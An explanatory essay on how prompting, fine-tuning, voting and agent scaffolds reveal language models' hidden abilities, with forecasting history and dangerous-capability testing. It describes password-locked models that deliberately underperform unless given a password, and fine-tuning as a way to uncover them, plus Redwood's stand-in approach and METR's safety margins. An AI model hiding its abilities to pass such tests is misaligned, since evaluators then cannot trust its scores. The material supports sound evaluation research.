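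The result varied with the task. In last-letter concatenation, even the 8-billion-parameter PaLM outperformed the largest one when only the smaller model wrote out steps, so writing out steps helped more than making the model 67 times larger. On GSM8K, the same small model scored only 4.1% with steps. Davidson and colleagues also found smaller gains when they used results from newer models.

Step-by-step prompting needs no extra training, but the 2023 paper "AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining" estimates that it makes each answer up to ten times as expensive. Most of the other methods reviewed in the paper improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Those that required fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

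They calculated these figures from other people's published results and have little confidence in any single one. A ninefold gain on one test also doesn't make a model as good in general as one trained with nine times the compute, because extra training usually improves many abilities at once. The measure can't be used when a model can't do a task at all without the improvement, as with some tasks that need tools. It is most useful for showing that a cheap change after release can match an expensive training run, and that many more people can afford the change.

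### Fine-tuning as a search

People who look for a better prompt have to guess. Fine-tuning does much of this search automatically.

Greenblatt and colleagues tested how well this works on password-locked models, which performed like much weaker models unless given the password. The researchers tried to restore full performance without it. Hofstätter and colleagues used the same kind of model a year later.

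A few good demonstrations usually restored most of the lost performance. A single demonstration was often enough for tasks with long answers, such as writing programs, while a multiple-choice exam took a few hundred. Training on one recognisable type of problem also restored performance on other types. Where the researchers had no good demonstrations but could tell good answers from bad ones, reinforcement learning recovered most of the loss if the model's first attempts weren't too poor.

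When the demonstrations were often wrong, or the model couldn't imitate them well, fine-tuning left the model below its full performance no matter how many the researchers used. This would be a serious problem with a model that is better at a task than the people writing the demonstrations. Fine-tuning also doesn't show what a model could do with tools or with software that lets it work through a long task.

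Results like these help answer the objection that nobody can show that a model lacks an ability. Suppose a tester initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability. If a quick trial of a few prompts finds the ability 30% of the time when it exists, a failed trial lowers the tester's estimate only to 0.35/0.85, or 41%. If a thorough search finds it 90% of the time, failure lowers the estimate to 0.05/0.55, or 9%. Researchers can estimate these detection rates from experiments with planted abilities. But the rates may differ for abilities that nobody planted, and Greenblatt and colleagues note that researchers know of only a few natural cases.

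### The extrapolation of 2021

In October 2021, Cobbe and colleagues estimated that a fine-tuned model would need 10¹⁶ parameters, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3 has, to solve 80% of GSM8K. They assumed that accuracy rises by the same amount each time the number of parameters grows tenfold.

Two of the scores from that work show roughly how such a calculation goes. The 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of the problems and the 175-billion-parameter model 33%, a rise of about 8.5 points per tenfold increase in size. At that rate, gaining the remaining 47 points to reach 80% would take another 5.6 tenfold increases, to 6 × 10¹⁶ parameters. At 10 points per tenfold increase, the answer would be 9 × 10¹⁵, about a seventh as many. Small changes in the slope greatly change estimates this far beyond the data.

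By May 2022, PaLM had reached 74.4% with 540 billion parameters, less than one ten-thousandth of the estimated number. Wang and colleagues also report 78.0% for code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model related to GPT-3. Both scores are a little below 80% but far above what the trend implied for models of this size.

Prompting accounts for only part of the improvement. Cobbe and colleagues' models wrote out their steps and had a calculator, so the extrapolation already reflected the value of written steps. Prompting also worked poorly on GSM8K with OpenAI's earlier models. With worked exemplars, code-davinci-001 solved only 14.6% of the problems, less than half the score of the fine-tuned GPT-3. The newer models were better mainly because of their size and training. Worked exemplars revealed their ability without fine-tuning on thousands of solutions, and voting then added about 18 points.

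Cobbe and colleagues called the extrapolation naive and used it to argue for a change of method, not to predict what would happen. Their verifier had already raised GPT-3's score to 55%. As an argument for new methods, the extrapolation was sound, since changes of method did turn out to matter a great deal.

A trend measured with one prompting method predicts results only for that method. *NN Inner Monologue* calls it "hidden scaling" when larger models improve with written steps but their scores with an ordinary prompt stay flat. Someone who has only the flat scores cannot tell how quickly the scores with written steps rise as models get larger.

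### The forecasters and Minerva

Professional forecasters made a larger error on MATH, a set of competition problems much harder than GSM8K. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, whose research group had released MATH, set up a contest with prizes for predicting the best scores on four tests. The best published result on MATH was then 6.9%, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022, 21% a year later, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that they predicted even this much progress.

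On 30 June 2022, the day the first forecast came due, Google presented Minerva, which scored 50.3% on the MATH benchmark. The forecasters had expected progress of that size to take almost four years. They had also underestimated progress on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, where they predicted a best score of 57.1% and the actual best was 67.5%. Both results were outside the ranges they had given a 90% probability. But progress was slower than they expected on a test of recognising deliberately altered images.

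Minerva is a PaLM model that Google trained further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. Lewkowycz and colleagues report scores for PaLM, for Minerva, and for Minerva with a majority vote, so readers can separate the effect of the further training from that of the vote. The last row gives results on a set of university-level science problems.

| Test | PaLM, 540 billion parameters | After further training | With majority vote as well |
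|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |
| GSM8K | 56.5% | 58.8% | 78.5% |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 58.7% | 63.9% | 75.0% |
| University science problems | 7.1% | 17.6% | 30.8% |

PaLM, one of the largest models of the day, scored only 8.8% on MATH with a prompt that already contained four worked solutions. This was less than the forecasters had predicted, so step-by-step prompting alone would not have surprised them. Further training, which turned PaLM into Minerva, added 24.8 points, and voting among several answers added another 16.7. Even the smallest Minerva, with 8 billion parameters, reached 14.1% with a single answer.

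*Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability* (2026) attributes Minerva's gains largely to chain-of-thought prompting and to choosing among sampled answers. This is right for GSM8K, where further training added only 2.3 points, but not for MATH. The results probably differ because PaLM could already do school arithmetic and mostly needed to do it more reliably, but had seen much less of the mathematics in competition problems.

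Written steps still contributed to the surprise, because voting works best when a model can reach an answer in several ways. OpenAI's davinci-002, which Google's researchers tested under the same conditions, scored 19.1% on MATH without voting or Google's extra training, which was already above the forecast. The forecasters' starting figure of 6.9% was also a poor guide to what existing models could do, since it came from GPT-2, a 2019 model. They had to guess how much of the low score was due to hard problems and how much to an old model and a simple method.

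Progress on MATH remained faster than the 2021 forecasts. *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus to predict the best result by the start of 2025. That result was 94.8%, while the contest forecast for mid-2025 had been 52%. By then, developers were training models specifically to reason, so prompting explains little of the later rise.

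Later forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the median predictions in a survey with the best results of 2025.

| Test | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, security competitions | 62% | 82% |

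One forecast was almost exact, one was too high and two were too low, whereas in 2021 both forecasts for language models were too low. The people surveyed may have learned to expect gains from better methods as well as better models. But they were also forecasting only about a year ahead and had recent scores from strong models to start from, so the comparison can't show how much they had learned from 2022.

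### Tests for dangerous abilities

A score that understates a model's ability does little harm to most users. But someone deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know that it can't do something dangerous, and a low score doesn't establish this because it is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tries to address the problem in its example protocol (METR, 2024). Testers first search for a good setup on one set of tasks, then run the model on a separate set, with a suitable token limit for each task and a suitable number of attempts. Using separate tasks avoids the error of picking the luckiest prompt. The token limit matters too, because a reasoning model that has to stop early is in much the same position as GPT-3 was when it had to answer at once.

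The protocol also adds a safety margin, for two reasons given in a companion report from METR (2024). The developer may improve the model before the next round of tests, and outsiders may also find improvements, especially if they steal the weights. To estimate how large the margin should be, METR built a series of agents (programs in which a model carries out tasks over many steps) on versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It then measured how much OpenAI's later training and modest further work improved their results. METR calls the resulting predictions rough.

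Davidson and colleagues recommend a similar "safety buffer", in which developers put protective measures in place before a model reaches the level of ability they consider dangerous. The size of the buffer is hard to choose. A tester who measured PaLM at 17.9% on GSM8K in 2022 and added a generous 20 points would have allowed for 37.9%, about half the score the model could already reach with worked examples and a majority vote over its answers.

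Fine-tuning can reduce how much the margin has to cover. Greenblatt and colleagues wrote in 2024 that major AI companies planned to use fine-tuning when testing their models, citing documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These companies therefore did not plan to rely on prompting alone to find a model's abilities.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes another approach, which aims to put an upper bound on risk. Testers replace the model they don't trust with a stand-in that is at least as dangerous. If even the stand-in can't cause serious harm under the conditions of the deployment, the model shouldn't be able to either. A suitable stand-in may be hard to build if those conditions keep changing. It is especially hard to build one for a model whose weights are public, because new training methods or software could greatly improve the model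 after testing.

### How much of this came from the 2022 finding

Researchers had other reasons to distrust low scores. Brown and colleagues had shown in 2020 that a few exemplars could greatly improve GPT-3's results. In 2021, Reynolds and McDonell found that a plain prompt without exemplars produced better French-to-English translations than OpenAI's ten-exemplar prompt. Later, users kept finding prompts that brought back behaviour developers had trained their models to avoid. Branwen's maxim also predates Wei and colleagues' paper by a year and a half, so the principle can't have come from that paper.

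Step-by-step prompting was one of several influences on testing and forecasting, though an unusually clear one, since anyone with access to a large model could repeat the result with a single phrase. Greenblatt and colleagues cite 2022 work by Wei and colleagues when they say that prompting doesn't reliably bring out a model's best performance. Davidson and colleagues include chain-of-thought prompting among the 14 improvements they analyse in detail, and their case for a safety buffer rests on the whole group. By their measure, several of the others improved performance more. Verifiers, for example, helped on a mathematics test as much as increasing training compute more than 26-fold. Tools and agents also matter more for many dangerous tasks, because they allow a model to act.

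Another objection, that testers missed little because the method spread as soon as models were good enough to benefit from it, is largely right for GSM8K but not for the easier MultiArith problems. With worked steps in the exemplars, code-davinci-001 still solved few GSM8K problems, while its successor solved 60.1%, so a tester with the older model would have had no reason to expect such a large effect. On MultiArith, adding worked steps to the exemplars raised even the original GPT-3's score by 36 points, a substantial gain that testers missed.

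The objection is not very reassuring for people who test new models. If a method's benefit grows with the model, testers can't assume that a gap they measured on last year's model still applies. They have to retry even techniques that did nothing for an older model, because those may work well on a newer one.

### The gap after prompts

The part of the elicitation gap that came from direct answering has largely closed in models that write out steps by default, and testers no longer need to know a special phrase to get those steps. But other parts of the test setup can matter as much as the prompt.

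Davidson and colleagues report that in 2023, GPT-3.5 running inside an agent program called LATS outperformed GPT-4 with an ordinary few-shot prompt on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. LATS has the model explore several possible solutions, test its code and reflect on failed attempts. They estimate that GPT-4 took ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5, so on these problems LATS was worth at least a tenfold increase in training compute. It also made each answer about 80 times as expensive.

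The gain from LATS is different in kind from the gain from the trigger phrase. The phrase only started a chain of thought, and PaLM did the rest. LATS itself keeps track of the attempts and guides the search, and running the code gives the model information it didn't have before.

Which score to use depends on its purpose. Someone comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 should test both in the same setup. But people who misuse a model aren't limited to that setup, so the model's score in it may seriously underestimate what they could do.
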